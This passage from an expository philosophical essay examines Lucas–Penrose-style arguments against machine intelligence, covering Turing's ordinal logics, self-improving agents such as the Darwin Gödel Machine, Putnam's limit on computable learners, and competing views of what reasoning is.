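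In the long run, the price reaches exactly a dollar for every theorem of the chosen axioms and for no other statement. A logical inductor therefore ends up certain only of what one formal system can prove, although it also assigns reasonable probabilities to statements that the system can't settle.

### Penrose's "unassailable" conclusions

Penrose rejected the idea that errors offer a way out of his argument. He accepted that mathematicians often make mistakes, but held that these are correctable because mathematicians can measure them against an ideal standard. He asked how people could perceive and approach a non-computable ideal if they were themselves computational. In *Shadows of the Mind*, his imaginary robots attach a star to conclusions they consider "unassailable", and only these conclusions count in the argument.

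McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, considered whether publication in a good journal is what corresponds to the star in actual mathematics. But in 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody published the flaw in it until 1890. The conclusion was true, but a step in the proof was false. McDermott then suggested waiting a century after publication, but some errors have lasted longer than that. He complained that Penrose wants unassailability to be "both informal and guaranteed accurate".

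Penrose replied that such errors were correctable, and that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that succeeded in 1976. That is true, but in 1885 mathematicians had no way to tell Kempe's proof from a sound one. Penrose had also suggested removing chance errors by having many copies of a robot vote, but a vote among mathematicians in 1885 would presumably have upheld Kempe's proof.

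"Unassailable" might mean that mathematicians have approved a conclusion by some definite date. They sometimes approve falsehoods, so these conclusions don't meet the condition for Gödel's theorem. Or it might mean that mathematicians would never withdraw the conclusion, however long they went on checking. These conclusions resemble the final answers of E, a program of a few lines. E's answers approach a standard that no program can meet directly, since no program can list exactly the programs about which E's final answer is "does not halt". This answers Penrose's question about how something computational could approach a non-computable ideal. So even if mathematicians' final conclusions went beyond every sound formal system, the mathematicians could still be running a program.

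Penrose tried to close this gap with an argument that needs only finitely many conclusions. In McDermott's reconstruction, mathematicians have, say, 500 years to answer a question of a certain length and another 500 to look for mistakes. If a computable formula sets the waiting period for longer questions, a program could simulate the mathematicians, wait for the set time and collect only the surviving answers. If every surviving answer is true, the program is sound. Its text needs little more than the simulation, the formula and a limit on question length, so we can choose a limit high enough to allow questions about the program itself. A construction like G's then gives a truth that the simulated mathematicians do not establish by their deadline.

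McDermott accepted this much and called it ingenious. But to recognise the missing truth, somebody must know that errors are always found before the deadline, and he doubted that anyone could ever prove this. E shows that a reasoner can correct all its mistakes even though no such deadline exists, because no computable waiting period is long enough for every test program.

Penrose objected that only a "conspiracy" could then prevent a program from weeding out the errors, since only finitely many conclusions are involved. McDermott noted that, for any length, some program contains a table of exactly the true statements up to that length. But the errors could remain without a conspiracy, because we may have no way of telling which of the possible tables is the correct one.

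Penrose also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. Russell's paradox is some evidence against this, since physicists and engineers kept using calculus while logicians repaired the axioms. A contradiction in one area of reasoning need not spread to the others. McDermott describes a program that replies sensibly to "The earth is flat" but contradicts itself about everything else.

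### What a machine gains by changing its mind

For a program that receives no input, some formal system contains everything it ever prints. If the program corrects itself, its output includes both its mistakes and their corrections, so the formal system is inconsistent and does not show which conclusions will last. There may be no program that prints all the lasting conclusions and nothing else. A fixed program can therefore settle on conclusions that no single sound formal system contains, and premise 2 fails for these conclusions even in its weak form. Lucas's machine could not do this because it could never retract a formula it had printed.

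Being able to revise its answers doesn't let a machine determine when an answer is final. If E has been running a test program for a billion steps, a person who needs to act today still doesn't know whether E will later retract "does not halt". Revision also doesn't remove a falsehood that no later observation or proof exposes. An engineer who wants guaranteed answers can accept only those that a proof assistant has checked, but each of them is then a theorem of the proof assistant's formal system.

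## Machines that change their own rules

The halting checker E revises its answers but always uses the same method. People seem to change their methods too, as when a student learns algebra or a mathematician adopts a new axiom. In his 1950 paper, Turing noted that a learning machine may look paradoxical, because its rules of operation already determine how it will react whatever happens to it, and so cannot change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which have "an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the United States Constitution, which stays largely the same while Congress passes and repeals laws.

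A simple spam filter works in this way:

1. Every word starts with a score of 0.
2. When a message arrives, add up the scores of its words. If the total is above 0, block the message.
3. If the user says that a message was spam, add 1 to the score of each word in it. If the user says that it wasn't, subtract 1.

On Monday the message "free prize" arrives. Its total is 0, so the filter lets it through, and the user reports it as spam. "Free" and "prize" now score 1 each. On Tuesday the filter blocks "free lunch", which has a total of 1. The user objects, so "free" drops back to 0 and "lunch" to −1. On Wednesday the filter lets "free lunch" through and blocks "free prize". The three numbered rules stayed the same throughout, but for one day the filter also followed the rule "block messages that contain *free*", which nobody had written and which the user's objection removed.

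Some programs go further and rewrite their own instructions. Copeland quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing proposed this as the way to make a machine learn from experience, and imagined that after a while the instructions "would have altered out of all recognition". Even then, the processor keeps fetching and carrying out instructions in the same way. If we count that cycle as the program and the instructions as its data, the machine still follows a fixed program.

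So a machine with fixed rules can learn, but those rules might still limit what it can ever know. Turing had studied a mathematical version of this question years earlier.

### Adding axioms without end

A consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, but anyone who trusts the system can add its consistency as a new axiom. Turing (1938), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, his doctoral dissertation, asked how far we could get by doing this repeatedly. In a simplified form, the stages are:

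- Stage 0 is ordinary arithmetic.
- Stage 1 adds the axiom "stage 0 is consistent", stage 2 adds "stage 1 is consistent", and so on.
- Stage ω (omega) comes after all the finite stages and combines all their axioms.
- Stage ω+1 adds "stage ω is consistent", and the process continues from there.

Mathematicians call the numbers for such positions *ordinals*, and Turing called his systems ordinal logics. The axiom added at stage ω+1 has to describe infinitely many earlier stages in one finite sentence, which it does using a program that lists them. Many programs produce the same list, and what stage ω+1 can prove depends on which one we use.

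Turing showed that if a program P never halts, we can choose the listing program so that stage ω+1 proves "P never halts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives the construction, which in terms of programs is as follows:

1. Write a program L to list the stages that make up stage ω. At its *n*th step, L runs P for *n* steps. If P hasn't halted, L lists stage *n*. If P has halted, L lists stage ω+1 instead. (L can refer to a stage that depends on L by the same kind of self-reference that G uses.)
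2. P never halts, so L lists exactly the finite stages, as it should.
3. Now reason inside stage ω+1. If P ever halted, stage ω would include stage ω+1, and with it the axiom "stage ω is consistent". Stage ω would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.
4. Stage ω+1 has the axiom that stage ω is consistent. So P never halts.

Every truth of the form "this program never halts" is provable at some version of stage ω+1, which seems to overcome Gödel's theorem. But Turing wrote that the result was "of no value". If Fermat's last theorem was true, the result would allow a proof of it, but only to somebody who had already assumed the theorem by accepting the description of the stages. Similarly, we can know that L lists the finite stages and nothing else only if we already know that P never halts.

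The proof does not depend on the infinitely many consistency axioms. A shorter version of the trick uses a program that lists the axioms of ordinary arithmetic and adds "0 = 1" if P ever halts. Since P never halts, the list contains only the axioms of arithmetic. But the statement "the system with the axioms on this list is consistent" implies that P never halts, so adding that one statement to arithmetic is enough to prove this.

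A program can easily write the listing program L for any given P, but if P halts, L is faulty and the resulting stage ω+1 is inconsistent. Somebody therefore has to separate the good listing programs from the faulty ones. A program that printed all the good ones and no faulty ones would in effect print every program that never halts. We could then determine whether any program halts by running it while checking whether it appears on the list. No program can solve the halting problem, so the choice of stages can't be left to a program.

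Turing hoped that his method would prove every truth of arithmetic, not only those about programs that never halt. Feferman showed in 1962 that it doesn't, but that it would with a stronger kind of axiom. Turing's axioms had the form "if the system proves this sentence, the sentence is true", with one axiom for each sentence. Feferman's had the form "for every number *n*, if the system proves that *n* has this property, then *n* has it", so one axiom covers infinitely many sentences. With these axioms, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025), in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, found simpler proofs and worked out how many stages different kinds of sentence need. ω+1 stages, suitably described, are enough for every true sentence of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*…".

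Feferman's theorem has the same circularity as Turing's, because recognising the right stage is at least as hard as recognising the truth it proves. Some single paths through the stages prove every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying those truths.

Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, described a later restriction that avoids the circularity by admitting a stage only after its description has been recognised as good. But if an earlier stage has to prove that the description is good, a program can apply the restriction, and the whole sequence amounts to one formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

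Turing thought that mathematical reasoning combined ingenuity, which finds useful arrangements of steps, with intuition, which makes spontaneous judgements. In a program that searches through every possible proof, he wrote, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". In an ordinal logic, intuition is needed only to judge whether the description of a stage is a good one.

### A different machine at each stage

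In about 1940 Turing wrote to his former teacher, the mathematician Max Newman, that we should think of "different machines allowing different sets of proofs". Choosing a suitable machine takes intuition, he thought, and the rest is mechanical. Copeland calls this the *multi-machine picture*. Applied to minds, it means that a person is equivalent to a different program at each stage of development. After the war Turing stopped writing about intuition and wrote instead about learning, which takes the mind from one program to the next.

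This gives a reply to Lucas. If Lucas thinks about some machine and proves a truth that it can't, then at that point he is not equivalent to that machine or any weaker one, but he may be equivalent to a stronger one. Turing made the same point in 1950 when he wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer still.

Even if every stage of a machine matches some program, there may be no single program that matches the whole sequence. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) gives an example. Suppose that in its *n*th year a mind knows a table of which of the first *n* programs halt on each of the first *n* inputs. Each year's table is finite, so some program contains it. But no program can take *n* and return the correct table for every *n*, because that would solve the halting problem.

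Gödel accused Turing of overlooking this kind of development. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) quotes his 1972 remark that mind, in its use, "is not static, but constantly developing". Sieg (2020) replies in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Gödel misread Turing. In Sieg's account, Gödel assumed that Turing's 1936 paper was meant to show that mental procedures never go beyond mechanical ones, but Turing accepted that people need non-mechanical steps to get beyond a particular formal theory.

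In *The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence*, Shagrir (2025) reports joint work with Ben Gershon that applies a similar idea to Turing's test. They read the machine in the test as "not a static machine but an enhanced machine". This would make the contest with a human fairer than Lucas's, in which a mathematician who can learn faces a machine that cannot. But if the machine's program is fixed, we still have to ask what enhances it.

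### One program all along?

Gödel stated the main objection in conversation with Wang. He imagined a series of ever better theorem-proving machines and said that if the overall plan for developing them is mechanical, the whole series can be "summarised in one machine".

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves a general version. Suppose an agent writes new versions of itself, tests them, rewrites the procedure that does the improving, and chooses a version to use. One program can simulate all this, however many revisions the agent makes. It stores the current version as data, runs it until it produces the next one, and then runs that. If the agent receives nothing from outside and all its versions assert only truths, the simulating program is sound. We can then build G for that program, and no version of the agent will ever assert the true sentence "G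 never halts".

The objection is correct about isolated machines, which cannot escape a limit on what their programs can compute by rewriting those programs. But we can infer little from this about how much such a machine can improve. Lu gives the example of an agent that solves a computable problem slowly and stores each answer in a table. The table can grow forever, so the agent answers more and more questions instantly, though what it can compute in principle never changes. Most differences between a novice and an expert could be of this kind.

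As in the parity argument, the objection also applies to people if they learn by computable laws, because a program that simulated a person and their surroundings would also simulate each change of mind.

### Teachers, data and chance

Neither people nor useful machines are isolated. What the spam filter blocks on Wednesday depends on its user as well as on its code.

Lu analyses this by counting everything the agent can consult as an extra resource. The agent can solve only problems that are computable with that resource. If a program passes each question on to a teacher, it can answer whatever the teacher can, though its code never changes. If the teacher is itself a computer program, the pair can do nothing that a single program couldn't. A finite file of lessons adds nothing either, because somebody could have written the same file into the program at the start. The same is true of all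 the data any AI system has been trained on, and of everything a person has read or heard.

Outside information can still be indispensable. Suppose somebody secretly chooses 0 or 1 and nothing reveals the choice. Neither a machine nor a person could work it out with certainty by reasoning alone, but one truthful message would be enough. Much of what people know about the world, such as the name of a street or the result of an experiment, also has to come from outside.

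Turing also wanted learning machines to include a random element, and Copeland suggests that Turing might have given randomness as the source of any uncomputability in a mind's development. An endless series of coin tosses will almost certainly form a sequence that no program could print, but it won't help a machine find out which programs halt. Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in 1956 that if a machine that tosses fair coins has a chance above zero of printing exactly a particular set, some ordinary program can print that set without coins. Chance can therefore make a machine's history unpredictable without letting it reliably recognise the truths that Lucas had in mind.

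Many machines today learn from people, so a critic may object that their intuition is still human. But people also learn most of their mathematics from other people, and a person or machine that has learned a method can use it without the teacher. Machines can also run experiments and collect data directly. If the physical world contains some uncomputable source of truths, as Penrose believes, a machine with suitable instruments could use it too. The reply from outside information therefore works equally well for people and machines, unless somebody shows that only people have access to such a source.

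### Programs that rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber specified the *Gödel machine* in the 2000s. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial axioms describe its hardware, its code and its goal. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, point out that the machine may replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from the original ones, and change its goal only if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old. It has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, however good. So even a machine that can change all its code can be limited to beliefs that follow from its original axioms, at least about its own rewrites.

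The systems that people have built use testing instead of proof. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits to researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus ordinary code that lets the model read and edit files and run programs. The agent edits this code to produce a new agent, which the system tests on programming problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the system keeps an archive of agents, which grows into a branching tree, instead of always working from the current best. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still have a successful descendant.

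| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | all its code, if it proves the change useful | the consequences of its first axioms | none, as it is a specification |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | its own Python code | the language model | 17% to 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | its own Python code, including how it edits itself | the language model, the tests and the goal | 20% to 50% |
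| Huxley–Gödel Machine | its own code | the language model and the goal | reached 56.7% |

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports the scores, each the share of problems solved on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real faults and requests from open-source software. The subsets and language models differ, so the rows don't show which system is best. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, solved 34 of 60 problems (56.7%). A more recent system by Liu and colleagues solved 47 of 60, but it used a different language model, which may account for much of the difference. Choosing the highest scorer among many agents can also reward luck, especially on so few problems. AIDE² guards against this by keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

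The objection that a self-modifying machine is still one fixed program fully applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its language model, archive, tests and random choices together make up one unchanging program with a source of chance. But that program still more than doubled its score with the same language model, and nobody had worked out the final agent's code in advance.

### Does open-ended intelligence need more than a fixed architecture?

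In October 2026 Hegelich and colleagues argued that no fixed architecture can be open-ended. Their argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

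The theorem concerns a machine that moves through a series of formal systems, each extending the last. Hegelich and colleagues assume that each new system brings a minimum amount of information that no short program could compute from the earlier ones. The proof is then brief:

1. Suppose that a fixed machine, with no input, produces such a series.
2. Anyone could print its first *n* systems by running a description of the machine and stopping after *n*. This takes the length of the description plus about 2 log₂ *n* bits to specify *n*.
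3. By the assumption, the complexity of the first *n* systems grows by at least some fixed amount with every step.
4. Steady growth eventually overtakes logarithmic growth, so the two requirements contradict each other.

For example, suppose the machine's description is a million bits long and each step adds one bit. After 1,100,000 steps the series must contain at least 1,100,000 bits of information, but a program of about 1,000,040 bits could print it.

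The proof is valid, and the theorem still holds if new information arrives only now and then, as long as it arrives at a steady average rate. But the claim that open-ended intelligence needs new information in this sense is doubtful. Coin tosses supply plenty of it without any intelligence. A mathematician who spent eternity proving ever deeper theorems from fixed axioms would supply almost none, because a short program can list every theorem of a formal system. Hegelich and colleagues reply to a related point, that a tiny program could print every possible series of systems, by saying that intelligence must select one of them. But an excellent selection can still follow a short rule.

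They list four things that might change to avoid the limit: the machine's language, its transition rules, its description of itself, and the information it receives from outside. If the machine makes the first three changes by its own fixed rules, the theorem covers them too, so only something from outside can help.

Hegelich and colleagues accept that the theorem applies to any individual agent, including a person, and they look for open-endedness in groups that share a lasting external memory. Such a memory can keep a group from eventually repeating itself, as any closed system with finitely many states must. But a fixed program with an unlimited notebook still satisfies the bound in line 2, so the memory alone adds no information of the kind they require. That information has to come from the environment, through differences in what the group's members observe. A single machine with a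 camera also receives information from its environment, so it is not a closed system of the kind the theorem describes.

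## Whether a program fixes the concepts a machine can form

A camera can bring a machine new information, but the program determines what the machine makes of it. A spam filter that keeps a score for each word can learn that "free" is suspicious. If all the spam began arriving at three in the morning, the filter would never notice, because it keeps no scores for times. Some philosophers and biologists think that every program is limited in this way:

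1. A program can represent only what its design provides for.
2. Learning selects from those possibilities or combines them.
3. A general intelligence sometimes finds possibilities outside its design.
4. So no program is generally intelligent.

On this view every machine is bound in its concepts, and people are not.

### Uses that nobody can list

Dreyfus made an early case for line 3 in *What Computers Can't Do*. A program that bets on horses could weigh the facts that usually matter, such as a horse's age, past results and jockey. But on a particular day the decisive fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. Almost any fact could matter in some situation, so no programmer can write them all down. Dreyfus thought experienced people don't need such a list because their skills, bodies and needs make the important things stand out,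 and that they couldn't turn this ability into rules.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply a similar thought to tools. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or something to crack coconuts on. They call such opportunities *affordances*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for what surroundings offer a creature with goals. They argue as follows:

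1. General intelligence involves finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell us that it cracks coconuts.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from an "ontology", a stock of objects, properties and relations that its designers defined in advance.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use that its ontology doesn't already imply.

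They accept that a planning program could work out that an engine block can crack a coconut from three facts: engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. But they say the program would have discovered nothing new. They compare programs to LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all fixed by the manufacturer. A person with sticky tape and a knife can ignore how the bricks are meant to fit.

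They apply the same reasoning to neural networks that learn from data, because the designers choose the variables and the measure of success.

### What a language can express

Roli and colleagues also describe a riddle that looks like a set of sums but is solved by counting the closed loops in the digits. An 8 has two loops, a 6 has one and a 7 has none. They take the riddle to require a switch from an algebraic view of the digits to a graphical one. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) states outright that an algorithm cannot switch frames.

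Yet a program can define "loop" from much simpler concepts. Suppose it starts with only a grid of black and white cells, and the relation of being next to each other horizontally or vertically. Here is an 8, with dots for white cells:

```
. . . . .
. # # # .
. # . # .
. # # # .
. # . # .
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

Three definitions are enough:

1. A white cell is *reachable* from another white cell if they are the same cell, or if it is next to a white cell that is reachable from the other.
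2. A white cell is *outside* if it is reachable from the edge of the grid.
3. A *loop* is a white cell that is not outside, together with every cell reachable from it.

The grid has 22 white cells, and 20 of them are outside. The remaining two can't reach each other, so the 8 has two loops, although the starting vocabulary had no term for loops. The same definitions work for digits of any size, because the first one refers to itself and so covers paths of any length.

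Adding a few operations for storing and comparing symbols makes the language universal, meaning it can express anything a program can compute. A finite alphabet then allows endlessly many definitions. The machine's design already provides for the concept of a loop, but only in the sense that the alphabet provides for novels nobody has written.

The same is true of uses for an engine block. A program that prints every possible text will eventually describe every use that anyone could put into words, but nobody can write in advance a list of only the real uses. The difficulty is to tell good ideas from bad ones, and a program can do some of this by trial. Given the shape of the block, the stiffness of metal and coconut shell, and the laws of mechanics, it could simulate many collisions and find that coconuts crack on the corners, although nobody gave it a rule about breaking things. Roli and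 colleagues could reply that the result was implicit in the simulation, but it was implicit in the physical world in the same way before any person discovered it.

### What a learner can find

A learner may be able to express a concept but have no realistic chance of finding it. A program that counts loops would be longer than 20 symbols, and in a language with 30 symbols there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ texts of exactly 20 symbols. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11,000 years to try them all.

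New definitions help because they shorten later ones. Once a learner has a name for loops, "has an even number of loops" takes a few symbols instead of a few hundred. In 2021 the computer scientist Kevin Ellis and colleagues published DreamCoder, a system that solves puzzles by writing small programs. It looks for pieces that its solutions share, names them and adds them to its language. Starting from operations on numbers and lists, it defined operations on vectors and used these to write laws of physics concisely. Its original language could also express those laws, but only in programs far too long for it to find.

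Roli and colleagues are right that finding a new use for an object can be very hard. They imagine a robot that knows nothing about breaking things, whose only tool is an engine block and whose goal is to open coconuts. It moves at random and at first cannot tell whether it is getting closer, so it would succeed only by luck. But a person who reaches for the engine block knows from years of dropping and hitting things that hard corners break shells. A robot that had learned from similar experience would not start with random moves either.

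### Do people gain new concepts by learning?

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning never increases what a mind can express. His argument is about people:

1. To learn a new concept, such as "flurg", is to guess which things are flurgs and test the guess against examples.
2. The guess has the form "something is a flurg if and only if it is …", and the learner must complete it with concepts they already have.
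3. If the guess is correct, those concepts could already express what "flurg" means.
4. So the learner gains a convenient new word, but no power to express something that was previously inexpressible.

Fodor concluded that people are born with everything they need to express any concept they will ever learn. Many philosophers find this hard to believe for concepts such as "carburettor". The usual reply is to reject line 1, because a brain might acquire a concept without stating a guess, for instance through gradual changes in the connections between neurons.

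Fodor's view is a problem for the argument against machines whether he is right or wrong. If he is right, the concepts people can form are limited from birth, yet people are generally intelligent. If he is wrong, some process gives people concepts they couldn't express before, and a critic has to explain why no program could go through a similar process. The critic can't cite gradual change in neural connections, because artificial neural networks also learn by changing their connections gradually.

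### Deciding what matters

A machine with endless possible definitions still has to decide which to try. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully capture how living things do this. Before a creature can solve a problem, they say, it has to turn a messy situation into a well-defined one by settling which features matter. They give three reasons why an algorithm can't do this:

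- The features that might matter don't form a definite set, because there is no end to the ways of dividing up the world.
- Relevant features have no property in common that a test could detect.
- If the choice of features is itself a problem to solve by searching, that search needs limits too. Setting them is a further problem, and so on forever.

The regress stops only a reasoner that must work out what is relevant before it does anything. Like the regress of Carroll's Tortoise, it ends with a mechanism that simply operates. In the spam filter, the user's reports change the scores, so that after a month "prize" matters and "Tuesday" doesn't, although the program never contained a step for deciding which words were relevant. The filter responds only to words, but an eye has a similar limit, since it responds only to light.

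Jaeger and colleagues hold that every organism, even a bacterium, can tell what is relevant. They describe a bacterium that meets a nutrient and a toxin in the same place and has to respond to both. But the gut bacterium *E. coli* steers with just five kinds of receptor, and its genes fix what these respond to. If it succeeds in picking out what matters, a short, fixed list of features can be enough to do so. Evolution does change the list over many generations, but a program can also make random changes and keep the ones that work.

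Roli and colleagues answer that simulated evolution always tends to get stuck. They say that in Avida, a virtual world where self-copying programs compete, the digital creatures could exploit only what the programmers had set up as possible food. This complaint is reasonable for a small, closed world, but it applies less to programs that act in the physical world, where the programmers did not decide what there is to find.

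Both groups argue that organisms differ from machines because organisms want things. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things are good or bad for it, whereas an algorithm has only the goals that somebody gave it. Even if this is true, it concerns where goals come from, and a machine told to cure a disease may need new concepts as much as a person who chose to cure it. Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that no internal history contributes. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that a language model's trained connection strengths and the text of the conversation so far are such a history.

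Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm can mimic the process, at least superficially. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would have no practical importance if nobody could tell a good enough mimic from a real agent. They reply that their account explains living things better. That may be a good reason to accept it in biology, but a mimic that found useful new concepts would be as competent as a real agent that found them.

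### Do machines need a perfect model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, and that the emulation would have to predict their behaviour. But the brain is a complex system in their sense. Averages over its past don't describe its future, and its next step may depend on its whole history, not just the last few steps. They conclude that no mathematical model can predict it well enough. The world a machine would have to act in is also a complex system, so a model trained on past data may lack what it needs later.

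Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have not proved that anything is impossible, since they offer no proof like the one for the halting problem. They often write only that *existing* or *known* mathematics cannot model complex systems, and when they extend the claim to future mathematics, they rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that the specialists they draw on for their account of complex systems call such systems algorithmic.

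He also questions whether a machine needs to emulate the brain. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, and a machine could likewise reach intelligent results without copying the brain. It doesn't need exact predictions either, since people hold conversations without being able to predict them and drive although they sometimes crash. Every model leaves things out, and a creature that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

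In their first edition Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Companies have since trained language models that converse at length on almost any subject, without a predictive model of anyone's brain.

### "Frozen" terms

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* offers what it presents as a proof that every finite system has blind spots that it cannot discover. Its main example is a pair of rules for addition, in which s(x) means the number after x:

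- 0 + x becomes x.
- s(x) + y becomes s(x + y).

These rules turn s(s(0)) + s(0), or 2 + 1, into s(s(s(0))), which is 3. Suppose two new symbols, *a* and *b*, stand for unspecified numbers. Neither rule applies to *a* + *b*, because *a* is neither 0 nor of the form s(x), so the expression is "frozen". The rules will never turn *a* + *b* into *b* + *a*, although the two are equal whatever the numbers are. According to the paper, the system can't express this fact about itself, because its rules act only on expressions, not on the rules themselves.

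The example is correct, but it shows only that these two rules are weak. Lean, which is also a finite program, can prove that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all whole numbers. It uses mathematical induction, the principle that a property holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next. The example also doesn't fit the paper's definition of a blind spot, which requires that the system can derive the frozen expression. These rules can't derive *a* + *b* because *a* is not in their vocabulary.

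The claim about self-discovery is false. Rules are text, so a program can treat them as data. A few lines of code could read the two rules, compare *a* with 0 and with s(x), and print "no rule applies to *a* + *b*". A program can examine its own rules in the same way, because it can reconstruct its own text, as the program G does. The paper's argument that the limit holds for every finite system assumes that no finite system can contain a description of itself, since the description would have to contain another, and so on without end. Self-copying programs are counterexamples. A formal system with enough arithmetic can even prove something about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

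The paper also says that a program can decide which statements a system derives because it can list all the derivations, but being able to list them doesn't guarantee being able to decide. That leaves the argument resting on Gödel's theorem, which requires a consistent system that can describe its own proofs. An appendix acknowledges that practical language models probably don't meet the second requirement and that the limit would also apply to people.

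### A limit on every computable learner

There is a genuine limit on learning, and its proof is short. Putnam published it in 1963 as a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to capture scientific reasoning from evidence in a formal system. Let P be any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. P can use any method, as long as it always gives an answer. Now construct a sequence:

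1. Run P on the empty sequence and write down the opposite of its prediction.
2. Run P on everything written so far, and again write down the opposite.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

P gets every digit wrong. Yet the sequence has a simple pattern, because these three steps are a program that prints it. So for every computable method of prediction, there is a computable sequence that the method never learns.

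Suppose P predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 in a tie. The construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could continue. We can improve P by having it predict continued alternation whenever the sequence has at least two digits and has alternated so far. The improved P fails on a different sequence, which begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.

Putnam's argument doesn't show that the learner P lacks the concept it needs. If P searches through programs in a universal language, one of them prints the sequence that defeats P. To produce the next digit, that program has to run P on the digits so far. If P tried to run the program to the end, P would be waiting for its own answer, and if P stopped the program after some time, it would always stop too soon. A teacher who knew the pattern could give P the answer, but P and a computable teacher together form another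 computable method, which some other sequence defeats.

If the laws that govern a person's brain and senses are computable, the limit applies to that person too. Someone guessing digits in a closed room would get every digit of some computable sequence wrong. If chance affects their guesses, the sequence can always take the digit they are less likely to choose, and they will be right about half the time at best. Constructing this sequence would take a complete simulation of the person, but much simpler programs defeat people in practice, as Turing's small program for the Manchester computer did.

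Somebody who thinks people escape the limit could deny that the laws governing the brain are computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, want researchers to take that possibility seriously. But they point out that nobody has proved that nature contains anything undecidable. Mathematicians have proved undecidability only in models of physics, and each proof relies on something infinite, such as unlimited precision.

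Putnam's limit applies whenever a program can describe how the person guesses. It would therefore apply even if the brain followed computable laws without computing anything, as the planets do in Dreyfus's example.

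## What reasoning is, and what AI systems do when they reason

Dreyfus gives the example of planets, which move as differential equations describe without using them. Similarly, when a person or a computer writes a valid proof, the rules of logic may have helped produce it, or the proof may only fit them. The argument against thinking machines is based on the view that reasoning is deriving statements by rules. On that view, a machine's fixed rules would be the rules of its reasoning.

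### Two ideas of reasoning

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning". He thought logicians add names to make a statement and add statements to make an argument, much as we add numbers. For example, "All sailors can swim" plus "Ann is a sailor" gives "Ann can swim".

In 1956 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw got a computer to reckon in this way. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs by working backwards from the statement it had to prove, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. In a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon proposed that physical systems that manipulate symbols have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They thought intelligence involved more than valid deduction. The Logic Theorist also used rules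 of thumb to choose what to try next, and these often didn't lead to a proof. But the programmers had written these rules, too, as instructions for handling symbols.

On another view, reasoning means responding to reasons, which are considerations that count for or against a conclusion. Smoke in a corridor is a reason to think there is a fire. If you then remember that your neighbour burns toast every morning, the smoke becomes a much weaker reason, though it is still there and you made no logical mistake. Adding a premise to a proof never weakens it in this way.

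The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic is not a theory of how to reason. Suppose Ben believes that a shop is open, and that if it is open, its lights are on. He walks past and sees dark windows. His beliefs now can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which one he should give up. The shop may have closed early, the power may have failed, or he may be looking at the wrong shop. To decide, he has to weigh his reasons for each belief, and a rule such as "from P and 'if P then Q', infer Q" doesn't do that.

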